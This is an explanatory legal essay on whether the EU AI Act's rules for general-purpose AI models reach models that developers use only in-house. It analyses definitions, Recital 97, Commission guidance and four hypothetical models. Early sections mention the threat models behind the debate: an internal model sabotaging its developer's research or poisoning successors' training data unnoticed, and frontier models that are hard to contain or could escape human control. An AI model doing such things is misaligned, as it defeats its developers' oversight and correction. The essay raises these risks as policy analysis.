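# Does the EU AI Act apply to general-purpose AI models that developers use only internally?

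## What internal deployment is and how the AI Act is built

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since February 2025. Chapter V regulates general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its duties fall on companies that place such a model on the Union market. But a company can also train a model and use it only internally, for its own staff. The Act's text is unclear on whether Chapter V then applies. Unlike California's frontier AI law, SB 53, the Act does not expressly mention "internal use". *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a longer legal commentary,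 both call the question open.

### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment means that a developer makes its AI model or system available for use only within its own organisation. Apollo Research and Pistillo both use the term this way, though some researchers find it too narrow. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does "privileged" work inside a lab, meaning work that shapes the lab's research or infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. The broader definition suits a paper about disclosure, because a released model that writes a lab's training code can do as much damage there as an unreleased one. The narrower definition is more useful for a question about the Act's scope, because the Act clearly applies to models already on the Union market, and the hard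 cases are models that have not reached that market.

The exclusivity is often temporary. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. In-house use can also begin before training ends. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account that its staff provisionally used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and that use grew over time. There may therefore be no single day on which development stops and deployment starts, which makes the AI Act harder to apply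 because it depends on such a date.

Other models may stay in-house permanently. A developer might judge a model too dangerous to sell, too expensive to run for customers, or more valuable as a private tool.

The work also varies. An in-house model may draft contracts for the legal department or help the human resources team with paperwork. It may run as a coding agent, using tools to read, write and execute code and working through a task with little or no steering. The most advanced use is automated AI R&D, in which AI models carry out the research and engineering that produce further AI models. Labs already use models for parts of this work, including generating training data and running evaluations. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its research team used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic's report that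 staff using Mythos Preview became on average four times as productive. Full automation of the research process was not yet feasible when Pistillo wrote in May 2026, but OpenAI had set a goal of building "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Internal deployment raises safety concerns partly because an in-house model may have access to the training infrastructure, the security controls and the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and outsiders rarely get to test it. Staff may also run "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Delaney and colleagues describe sabotage of the developer's own research as one of the main harms. A misbehaving model, or an employee misusing one, could poison the next model's training data, and the damage could compound over successive models without anyone noticing.

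Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal deployment is upstream of public deployment, because a model that is never released can still determine which models are released and when. This answers the objection that a tool nobody outside the company receives is the company's own affair. If they are right, a regulator that looks only at released products does so after many of the important choices have been made.

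### How far internal models lead public ones

By late 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal deployment, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. The Axios report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

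These sources are anonymous, but public results support what they told Axios about capability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Delaney and colleagues put the lead at weeks or months and think it has shortened since GPT-4. But a shorter lead may not contain less progress. AP (2026) reported an independent monitoring group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week lead contains as much progress as a three-month lead did before.

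Predictions about whether the lead will grow are informed guesses. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects it to grow because a public release takes work on safety classifiers, cloud partnerships, legal review and skills such as slide design, none of which helps a lab that mainly wants its model to build the next one. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view. Half of them expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some participants said that the pressure to earn money from a model, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting could work against keeping models internal. Labs could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one, in which case a regulator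 would learn little from a product launch about what the developer's own staff were using.

### A product-safety law with two kinds of product

The Act is modelled on EU product-safety law, which requires the maker of a lift or a medical device, for example, to show that it is safe before selling it. The European Commission makes this link itself, explaining that the Act classifies high-risk AI by its intended purpose, as existing product-safety legislation does. The Act also uses product-safety terms such as importer, distributor, conformity assessment, CE marking, withdrawal and recall. In a law of this type, most duties depend on a product reaching the market or its first user, and what happens before then is mostly left to the maker. A developer that uses its own model fits this scheme badly, since it need not supply the model to anyone else.

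The EU AI Act has rules for both AI systems and AI models. *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is the trained component inside a system. For example, the weights of a large language model on a server are a model, and adding a chat window, or a terminal and permission to run code, creates a system.

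The rules for AI systems depend mainly on how the systems are used. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that generate non-consensual intimate images. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, which carry the heaviest duties. At the third level, a chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. Most other systems carry no extra obligations.

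The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models separately because nobody can say in advance what they will do. It defines such a model by its generality, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build it into many different systems. The Commission guidelines of July 2025 add an indicative threshold for training compute of 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of a training run.

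The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold. Systemic risk means a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread widely. The European Commission's examples include help with chemical or biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. A provider can rebut the presumption by persuading the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold itself.

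Both numbers measure training compute, so a model used only internally can also exceed them. Compute therefore determines which duties a model would attract, but not whether those duties apply.

That second matter depends on who does what with the model. Article 3 defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. For systems, but not models, putting them into service is also enough. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A company that builds a system for its own employees can be both at once. The definition of deployer covers only systems, so nobody is the "deployer" of a model alone under the Act, though the industry commonly uses the term that way. Pistillo warns against confusing the two uses, because what AI companies call internal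 deployment is generally broader than what a "deployer" does under the Act.

Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, contains the same difference. In the amended text, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added new prohibitions, but left the market definitions unchanged.

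### The model duties and their dates

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content (Article 53, with some relief for open-source models). If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission (Article 52), evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on (Article 55). The systemic-risk duties matter more for a model used only internally. Such a model has no downstream companies that need documentation, but it would still be dangerous if it were stolen or escaped human control.

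Chapter V's duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 101, which covers fines for those providers, is in the Act's separate chapter on penalties and did not start to apply on that date, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The duties were therefore binding for a year before providers could be fined under that article. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission, which supervises these models through its AI Office, can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

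### Which texts carry weight

The sentences that deal most directly with a developer's use of its own model are in Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, rather than in its articles. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much legal weight a given sentence has.

The Act's articles are legally binding, while its recitals give the legislature's reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendment, says that recitals have no binding force of their own but that regulators and judges use them to interpret the articles. The same is true of the original Act's recitals. A recital can help decide between two possible readings of an article, but it cannot create or remove a duty against the article's clear words. Recital 97 will thus matter little to a lawyer who thinks "placing on the market" is clear and a lot to one who finds the phrase ambiguous.

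The Commission guidelines rank lower still. They do not bind courts, but they set out how the Commission, which imposes the fines, understands the law, so a cautious company will want a good reason to depart from them.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary code written by independent experts. A provider can sign it to show that it meets the model duties, or show this by other means. The code is quite relevant to in-house use. Delaney and colleagues point out that its definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself, and that it lists the capability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But the code explains how to fulfil duties that come from the Act, so it cannot extend those duties to models the Act does not cover.

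The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over how the Act is interpreted and can overrule the Commission's reading. Enforcement of the model duties began only four months ago, so for now the argument is mostly about the Act's wording.

### Four example models

Arguments about scope are easier to judge with a concrete example. Suppose a US developer with staff in California and an office in Dublin has trained four models.

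- Model A is a general-purpose model that the developer's staff use from January. The company releases it in the EU in July.
- Model B comes from a fresh training run of 5×10^25 FLOP, and the company never releases it. Staff everywhere, including Dublin, use it as a coding agent, both for the company's products and for building successor models.
- Model C is like B in every respect but one: only staff in California can use it.
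- Model D took 3×10^23 FLOP. The developer trained it solely for one interpretability experiment, a study of how a network works on the inside.

For A, the doubt is about the six months before release, since nobody disputes that the model duties apply from July. B is five times over the systemic-risk threshold, and because it came from a fresh training run, the company cannot be said to have already marketed it under another name. Its workload is also mixed, and code for a product on sale may get different legal treatment from code for the next training run. C differs from B only in geography, so any difference in result between them must come from the Dublin office. D used enough compute to suggest a general-purpose model, but less than a thirtieth of the systemic-risk threshold, and its single scientific purpose gives it the best claim of the four to a research exemption.

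## Why the Act covers models placed on the market but not models put into service

For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. In-house use looks much more like putting a model into service, so a developer that uses its model only internally has an obvious argument that the duties for general-purpose models do not apply. Whether this argument works depends on a few definitions in Article 3 and on three terms that the Act does not define.

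### The definitions, phrase by phrase

Article 2(1)(a) applies wherever the provider is based, so the US developer in the example cannot avoid the Act merely by having its headquarters in California. But the provider must place the model on the market "in the Union". How that requirement applies to a workforce spread over several countries is a separate question.

The definition of a provider in Article 3(3) also distinguishes systems from models. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and "places it on the market or puts the AI system into service". The word "it" refers to both systems and models, but the phrase about putting into service mentions only "the AI system". If the drafters had wanted in-house use of a model to make its developer a provider, "puts it into service" would have been shorter and more natural.

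The same sentence can also be read to mean that anyone who develops a model is a provider, and that the marketing condition applies only to a company that has someone else develop the model. This reading would make little difference, because Article 2(1)(a) covers a provider of models only when it places one on the market.

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the first making available of a system or general-purpose model on the Union market. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying the system or model on the Union market, for distribution or use, as part of a commercial activity. It does not matter whether anyone pays. The Act does not define "supply", "use" or "commercial activity", and most of the disagreement is about those terms.

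Putting into service, in Article 3(11), is also a form of supply, but the other elements differ.

| | Placing on the market (Articles 3(9) and 3(10)) | Putting into service (Article 3(11)) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI systems and general-purpose models | AI systems only |
| Act | First supply for distribution or use | Supply for first use |
| Recipient | Not stated | The deployer, or the provider itself ("own use") |
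| Place | "on the Union market" | "in the Union" |
| Setting | "in the course of a commercial activity" | Any |
| Purpose | Not stated | The system's intended purpose |

Own use thus appears in one definition only, and that definition does not mention models.

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended Articles 2 and 3 in 2026, but Articles 2(1)(a), 3(3) and 3(9) to 3(11) read the same in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 as they did in 2024. The Omnibus rewrote Article 2(2) on certain regulated products and Article 2(7) on data protection, and added Article 2(13) to limit overlapping requirements for high-risk systems. In Article 3 it revised the definition of a safety component and added definitions of two classes of smaller company. The unchanged wording is weak evidence that lawmakers were content with it, because the Omnibus did not address the scope of the model duties.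 Lawmakers described it as a set of targeted amendments to solve implementation problems, mostly with the rules for high-risk systems.

The drafters' reason for leaving models out of "putting into service" is uncertain. One likely reason is that the term depends on an intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines for systems only. A company builds a system for a particular purpose, such as screening job applications, but a general-purpose model by definition has no single purpose. Pistillo offers another explanation, which he calls speculative. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, so the legislature may have seen no need for the article itself to cover models put into service. If he is right, the legislature did not intend the omission as an exemption.

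The Act does not consistently reserve the term "putting into service" for AI systems. Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which exclude some research and testing, refer to "AI systems or AI models" and use the term for both. A lawyer can still argue that Article 2(1)(a) deliberately omits putting models into service, since Articles 3(3) and 3(11) make the same omission.

### The narrow reading and the Blue Guide

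On the narrow reading, a developer that uses a model only in-house never supplies it to anyone else, so it never places the model on the market and owes none of the Act's duties for models. Zhang Ying makes this argument in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article about the legal position of unreleased models. Zhang combines the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" with Article 3(63)'s exclusion of models used for research before they reach the market, and concludes that an OpenAI research model never meant for release falls outside Chapter V. Zhang regards this as a structural gap in the law and does not defend it as good policy. Zhang also accepts that there is real room for interpretation over tests that a provider runs before release.

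Kwon and Casper, who also want more oversight of in-house AI, draw a similar line in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. In their summary, the Act covers AI systems that a company puts to its own use, but covers general-purpose models when someone integrates them into a system. The narrow reading of "placing on the market" therefore has support beyond companies that want to avoid regulation. However, some lawyers, such as Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warn that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

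The best evidence from outside the AI Act on what its market terms mean is the European Commission's *Blue Guide*, a general guide to EU product rules last revised in 2022. The Act's definition of "making available" nearly copies the general definition that the guide explains. The drafters replaced "product" with AI systems and models and left out the word "consumption".

Under section 2.2 of the guide, making available requires an offer or agreement, which can be verbal, between "two or more legal or natural persons". The transaction can be a sale, loan, lease or gift, and it can transfer ownership, possession or some other right. It does not require physical handover. Section 2.3 applies the same requirement to placing on the market and adds that manufacture must be complete, so an agreement to supply something not yet built is not enough. That condition could matter for in-house use of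 snapshots during training, because a developer could argue that it had not finished making the model.

Section 2.3 also lists cases in which nobody places a product on the market. The first is a product "manufactured for one's own use", unless the relevant law covers own use. The guide lists several laws that do, including those on machinery that manufacturers build for themselves, measuring instruments, civil explosives and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The AI Act also covers own use of systems, under Article 3(11), but has no equivalent provision for models. If a court applied the guide's rule to the Act, it would include in-house systems and exclude in-house models, as the narrow reading does.

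However, *The New Blue* (2022), a summary of the revision by the law firm Cooley, reports that the sixth example in paragraph 2.12 of the guide treats products as placed on the market when a manufacturer supplies them for its own employees to use. Cooley notes that this appears to conflict with the own-use exclusion, which the Commission kept. Employees are natural persons, so a developer's engineers could count as the second party.

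The two passages can perhaps be reconciled by asking whether the employee receives any right in the product. When a phone maker gives its staff phones to take home, they gain possession of the phones. An engineer who sends instructions to a model on the company's servers gains nothing comparable, because the company is using its own tool through its staff. This distinction would preserve the narrow reading, but it is an inference, and a lawyer on the other side could cite the employee example as the Commission's own view.

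The Blue Guide is not decisive either. Cooley points out that it is not legally binding, although market surveillance authorities rely on it heavily. The Commission published it two years before the AI Act and wrote it mainly for goods such as toys, lifts and radio equipment, while noting that its definitions might be relevant to other laws that use the same concepts. Parts of the guide fit AI models poorly. For instance, it treats each item as a separate product, whereas a developer can serve one set of weights to millions of users.

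The Commission has already had to loosen the idea of a transfer for AI. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, its guidelines on general-purpose models count access through a web interface or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model) as placing on the market, even though an API customer never owns or possesses the model. The guidelines still keep the requirement of a second party, since the customer is someone other than the developer.

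### Pistillo's broad reading

Pistillo shows that the same definitions can support the opposite result. He develops the argument for AI systems and then extends it to general-purpose models, in four steps:

1. "Supply" means no more than making something available. The Act does not define the word, but EU product laws use the two expressions for much the same thing.
2. "Use" has a wide meaning. The Act does not define it either, and the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices call for a broad understanding.
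3. "In the course of a commercial activity" includes use in a company's own business.
4. Supply can be free of charge, so there need not be a sale. A company can benefit commercially from a tool that merely makes its internal work more efficient.

It follows that a developer places a model on the market when it makes the model available for use on the Union market in a business-related context, including its own business. Giving staff in an EU office access to the model would then count as placing it on the market.

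The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Pistillo supports with two texts. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as "providing goods in a business related context". The Deforestation Regulation of 2023, an EU law on goods associated with forest loss, defines the same phrase to include, as Pistillo quotes it, "use in the business of the operator or trader itself".

Section 2.2 of the Blue Guide, read in full, gives him little support. It contains the sentence on commercial activity, but it also requires two persons. The Commission wrote that sentence to explain how to tell a business from a charity or hobbyist that occasionally supplies goods. A business context is one condition for making a product available, but someone must still receive the product.

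The Deforestation Regulation is better support, because it expressly defines the AI Act's phrase to include use in a company's own business. But the definition also shows that EU lawmakers can include own use when they want to. They adopted it in May 2023, a year before the AI Act, and did not copy it into the Act. The laws also address different problems. Deforestation happens before the timber reaches the EU, so the harm is the same whether the importer sells the wood or burns it in its own boilers. A supporter of the broad reading could answer that a dangerous model is similar, since someone can steal it whether or not it has customers.

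Another argument for the broad reading is that Article 3(11) refers to the "supply" of a system for the provider's own use, so a company can evidently supply something to itself under the Act. If "supply" has the same meaning in Article 3(10), the narrow reading cannot rest on that word alone and has to rely on the surrounding words, especially "on the Union market", and on the absence of any mention of own use in Article 3(10).

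Pistillo also sees confirmation in the Commission guidelines, which list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. According to Bird & Bird, the example covers only processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission evidently accepts that some in-house use can count as placing on the market, but it has not adopted the view that all business use does.

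Pistillo himself raises the most serious objection. If business use by the provider is already placing on the market, the term "putting into service" adds almost nothing. It would differ only in also covering use outside a business context, such as when a ministry builds a system for its own civil servants. He acknowledges that the broad reading may not match the natural meaning of "placing on the market", and that it "may risk eroding most of the difference" between the terms. He also notes that the definitions refer to different places, which may add to the doubt. Making available happens "on the Union market", while putting into service happens "in the Union".

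The objection is stronger for general-purpose models than for systems. A system is covered whether it is placed on the market or put into service, so an overlap between the two terms would change few outcomes. But the drafters left "putting into service" out of the rule for models in Articles 2(1)(a), 3(3) and 3(11), and the broad reading would cancel the effect of that choice. Nearly every developer of large general-purpose models is a business, so under that reading the omission would exempt hardly anyone, apart perhaps from a public body that trained a model for itself. Courts are generally reluctant to interpret a law in a way that leaves some of its words without a function.

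Pistillo has a better argument from the Act's purpose. If in-house general-purpose models and the systems built on them were both exempt, the Act would still cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models, but not the models most likely to pose systemic risk. He calls this an enforcement distortion. He also mentions a possible reply, that the duties for models are a "light" version of those for systems and might be expected to apply less widely.

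The distortion is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because the narrow reading need not exempt AI systems built on in-house models. A coding agent built on such a model is still an AI system that the company has put into service. But the heavy duties for systems depend on what they are used for. A developer that sorted its own job applicants with a small specialised model could have a high-risk system, while a coding agent built on a far more capable model might attract few duties. That is an odd result for a law concerned with systemic risk. A court could rely on this to choose between two plausible meanings of "supply". It would be harder for the court to add putting into service as a second trigger for models, because the legislature included only placing on the market.

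On the definitions alone, the narrow reading is better. Pistillo does not rely on the broad reading either. He is more persuaded by the argument, based on Recital 97, that a model counts as placed on the market through the system that contains it.

### Supply from a parent company to an EU subsidiary

The narrow reading assumes that "in-house" means inside one legal person, but large companies are seldom a single legal person. A US parent may own a model while a separate company employs the staff in Europe. The Dublin office in the example could be a branch, which is legally part of the US developer, or an Irish subsidiary, which is a separate legal person.

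A branch raises no new difficulty because it is not a separate legal person from the developer. The developer cannot make an agreement with its own branch, and the branch's use of the model in Dublin is the developer's own use.

A subsidiary is a separate legal person from its parent, so the two need some arrangement before the subsidiary's staff can use the parent's model. Such an arrangement appears to meet the Blue Guide's test, because it is an agreement between two legal persons that gives one the right to use something the other has made. The context is plainly business-related, and it does not matter whether the subsidiary pays. The guide also always classifies a manufacturer's first supply to a distributor or an end-user as placing on the market, and a subsidiary that uses the product itself looks like an end-user.

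According to a footnote to that passage, the distribution chain can be the manufacturer's own commercial chain. This seems to be aimed at sales companies that pass goods on to customers, so it does not settle whether the definition covers a transfer to a subsidiary that keeps the product for its own staff. However, it suggests that common ownership alone does not exclude a transfer from the definition.

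Sections 2.2 and 2.3 contain no rule on corporate groups, so the parent could argue that the group's use is own use, and a court could agree. The parent could also point out that EU competition law often treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single undertaking. But the AI Act defines a provider as a "natural or legal person" or a public body, and the Blue Guide also uses persons as its unit, so a court would need some basis in the text to apply the competition-law approach.

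The parent could also argue that there might be no relevant transfer if the subsidiary received only a software licence, because the guide does not count the transfer of intellectual property rights. But the same reasoning would exclude API access, which the Commission treats as placing on the market even though the outside customer gets permission to use the model without owning or possessing it.

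A more technical answer is that the subsidiary receives a coding agent, which is a system, and not the model itself. The parent would then have placed a system on the market, and the status of the model inside it would again depend on Recital 97.

Under the narrow reading, supplying the model to an EU subsidiary probably changes whether the model duties apply to the parent. This is hard to defend as policy, because the same engineers could do the same work with the same model, and the parent's duties would depend on which company employed them. A court that disliked this result could treat the whole group as one user, so that neither arrangement triggered the duties, or it could prefer the broad reading, under which both would.

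### Model B under each reading

Under the broad reading, the developer places model B, its unreleased coding model, on the market when it first gives the Dublin staff access. It makes no difference whether Dublin is a branch or a subsidiary. At this stage, it also doesn't matter how much the staff use the model for product code and how much for work on successor models, since both are part of the developer's business. Unless one of the research exclusions applies, the developer must meet all the model duties, including those for systemic risk.

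The developer would therefore have to publish a summary of B's training content, which would reveal something about a model it might have preferred to keep secret. This duty makes more sense for a product on sale than for an internal tool, which gives the narrow reading some further support. The systemic-risk duties make sense for both.

Under the narrow reading, the outcome depends on whether the Dublin office is a branch or a subsidiary. If it is a branch, the developer has not supplied B to anyone. Going by Articles 2 and 3 alone, it then has no duties for the model, even though B exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. The separate rules for AI systems still apply, because the developer has put the coding agent into service for its own use. If the office is a subsidiary, the parent has probably supplied the coding agent to another company in the EU, and it would be unwise to assume that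 B is outside Chapter V.

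## When a model built into the developer's own system counts as placed on the market

On the AI Act's definitions alone, a developer that lets only its own staff use a model has probably not placed it on the market. But under *Recital 97*, in the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which a provider can do for its own use. The recital then makes an exception for some internal processes, but the next sentence, on models with systemic risk, seems to remove much of that exception. The argument that Chapter V covers internal deployment depends mostly on these few sentences.

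### Recital 97, sentence by sentence

The recital first distinguishes models from systems, for legal certainty. It gives software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as examples of ways to place a model on the market. These all normally involve a recipient outside the company, but the list is not exhaustive. The recital also gives a user interface as an example of a component that turns a model into a system, so adding a chat window for employees would be enough to make a model part of a system.

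Three sentences then cover when the model duties apply. The rules for general-purpose models also apply when a model forms part of a system. The duties start once the provider places the model on the market, which matches Article 2(1)(a). If the provider integrates its own model into its own system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", and the model duties should "continue to apply" alongside those for systems.

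That last sentence, the integration sentence, can be read in two ways. "Continue to apply" suggests that duties already applied to the model. The sentence might then only prevent a provider from arguing that Chapter V stops applying to a model it has already marketed once that model becomes part of a product. On that reading, though, there would be no need to "consider" the model placed on the market, because it would already have been placed there.

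The next sentence supports the wider meaning. It provides that the model duties "should in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. If in-house use never triggered the duties, an exception for some in-house use would be unnecessary. A developer could answer that "in any case" makes the sentence a reassurance, not an exception, but that does not explain why the drafters attached conditions to it.

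The recital then states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential for serious harm. It ends with models used only for research before they reach the market, which the Act's research exclusions also address.

Put together, these sentences give the following sequence:

1. Has the developer built its own general-purpose model into its own AI system? If not, the integration sentence does not apply, and the model stays outside Chapter V until the developer places it on the market in some other way.
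2. Has the developer made the system available on the market or put it into service, including for its own use? If not, the result is the same. If so, the model counts as placed on the market.
3. Does the model pose systemic risk? If so, the model duties apply and the exception is unavailable.
4. Does the developer use the model only for internal processes? If not, the duties apply.
5. Is any of those processes essential for providing a product or service to third parties? If so, the duties apply.
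6. Does the use affect the rights of natural persons? If so, the duties apply. If not, the exception lifts them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an online guide to the Act, reads the first two steps the same way. It adds that the provider must put the system into service in the Union, as Article 3(11) requires for own use.

The exception is easiest to apply to a modest model. Suppose a software company trains a language model with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. Its staff use the model only to search internal documents and summarise meetings. The model counts as placed on the market because the company has put a system containing it into service. But the company could sell all its products without that system, so the exception removes its duties for the model. The exception would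 stop applying if managers used the summaries to decide whom to promote or dismiss, because that would affect employees' rights.

### Whether the exception extends to models with systemic risk

The third step is less certain than it appears in the list. Under one sentence the duties "in any case" do not apply, and under the next they "always" do. These sentences conflict for a very capable model that does only non-essential internal work, and only one of them can apply.

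The sentence on systemic risk should probably prevail. It concerns a narrower class of models and gives a reason for treating them more strictly. If it did not prevail, it would add little, because providers already have duties for any model that is on the market and does not qualify for the exception. Similarly, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open-source models from some of these duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

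A developer could reply that the drafters meant only this relief for open-source models. It could also stress the word "relevant" and argue that no obligation is relevant to a model outside the Act's scope. This second argument works better against a broader reading, in which "always" extends the duties to every model with systemic risk, even one that the developer has never built into a system or put to use. That reading would contradict Article 2(1)(a) and the recital's own statement that the duties start when the provider places the model on the market. "Always" can therefore remove the exception, but not the requirement that the model be placed on the market.

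The developer might also argue that an in-house model does not pose systemic risk, but this argument would probably fail. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by the possibility that harm will spread "across the value chain", and a model that only employees can use has a small reach and no downstream customers. But classification depends mainly on capabilities, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out the argument that a highly capable model is safe because of the provider's mitigations. Restricting access to employees looks like such a mitigation.

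### The Commission's changing wording

The European Commission first gave its view in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from spring 2025. It wrote that a model counts as placed on the market if the provider integrates it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. It allowed an exception if the internal processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties, the rights of natural persons are not affected, and the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission thus combined the recital's last two steps of reasoning into one rule and resolved the conflict between "in any case" and "always" in favour of "always".

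The Q&A also changed how the exception works. The recital exempts a model from the duties, whereas under the Q&A a model that meets the three conditions does not count as placed on the market. The practical result is the same, but the difference affects whether the exception has a basis in the Act's articles.

In April 2025 the Commission's AI Office consulted the public on draft guidelines. In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the office quoted in full the integration sentence, the exception and the sentence on systemic risk, and promised to build on them. But none of its nine examples of placing on the market involved internal use. The ninth was a model that the provider integrates into its own products or services and makes available on the market.

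The final guidelines of July 2025 also give nine examples, in paragraph 53. The first eight are close to those in the draft. The ninth is new and covers a model that a company uses for internal processes that are essential to what it provides to third parties or that affect people's rights in the Union. The Commission therefore decided, after the consultation, to state explicitly that some internal use counts as placing on the market. A later version of the guidelines, which Pistillo cites, still contains the example.

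| Document | When in-house use counts | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 97 | The provider builds its own model into its own system and puts it into service, with an exception for some purely internal processes | "Always" subject to the relevant obligations |
| European Commission Q&A, spring 2025 | As in the recital, but the exception means that the model is not on the market | No exception |
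| AI Office draft, April 2025 | Quotes the recital, with no example of internal use | Quotes the recital |
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | The internal processes are essential or affect rights in the Union; separately, the recital's integration sentence | Not mentioned in the section on placing on the market |

Under the recital, the duties do not apply if a process is non-essential and leaves rights unaffected. The new example in the guidelines treats the model as on the market if the process is essential or affects rights. Logically, these are complementary parts of one rule, but the Commission also changed the wording. It dropped "purely" and the reference to the provider's "own" model, and it added "in the Union" after "natural persons". The example also does not require the developer to build the model into a system. Each of the first eight examples refers to the first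 time that someone makes the model available on the Union market, but the new example, the ninth, contains neither "first time" nor "on the Union market". It fits the definition in Article 3(9) less well than the others do.

The Commission asks readers in paragraph 54 to interpret all nine examples in line with the Blue Guide, Articles 3(9) and 3(10) and Recital 97, and to assess each case individually. But the Blue Guide's own-use exclusion weighs against the example of internal processes. Of these texts, only Recital 97 clearly supports it.

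Paragraphs 55 and 56 deal separately with models inside systems, quoting the integration sentence and presenting it as a special case "in addition to" the nine examples. Paragraph 56 contains no exception, so read alone it would count even the model that summarises meetings as placed on the market. The Commission is very unlikely to have meant this, because its ninth example would then have almost no purpose.

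The guidelines' section on placing on the market omits the recital's sentence on systemic risk, which the AI Office had quoted three months earlier. The Commission may have changed its mind, or it may have thought the recital clear enough. The second explanation is somewhat more likely, because the Commission still refers readers to the whole recital and nowhere in that section grants the exception to models with systemic risk. The Commission's later FAQ on the guidelines repeats the point about essential processes and rights, again without mentioning systemic risk in that context. A developer could reasonably complain that the clearest statement of the rule is in an older Q&A, and that the Commission did not carry over the condition stated there.

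The Commission wants every general-purpose model in use in the EU to meet the Act's requirements. In paragraph 58, it therefore treats a model as placed on the Union market when a company obtains it outside the EU, builds it into a system and puts that system into service in the Union. The model's developer may not have intended to supply the EU, and the company that built the system may want it only for its own use. If use inside the EU is what matters in that case, it would be strange for a developer to avoid the duties by building its model into its own system.

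### Why most in-house models are parts of systems

The integration sentence would achieve little if developers mostly used bare models. Pistillo argues that they do not.

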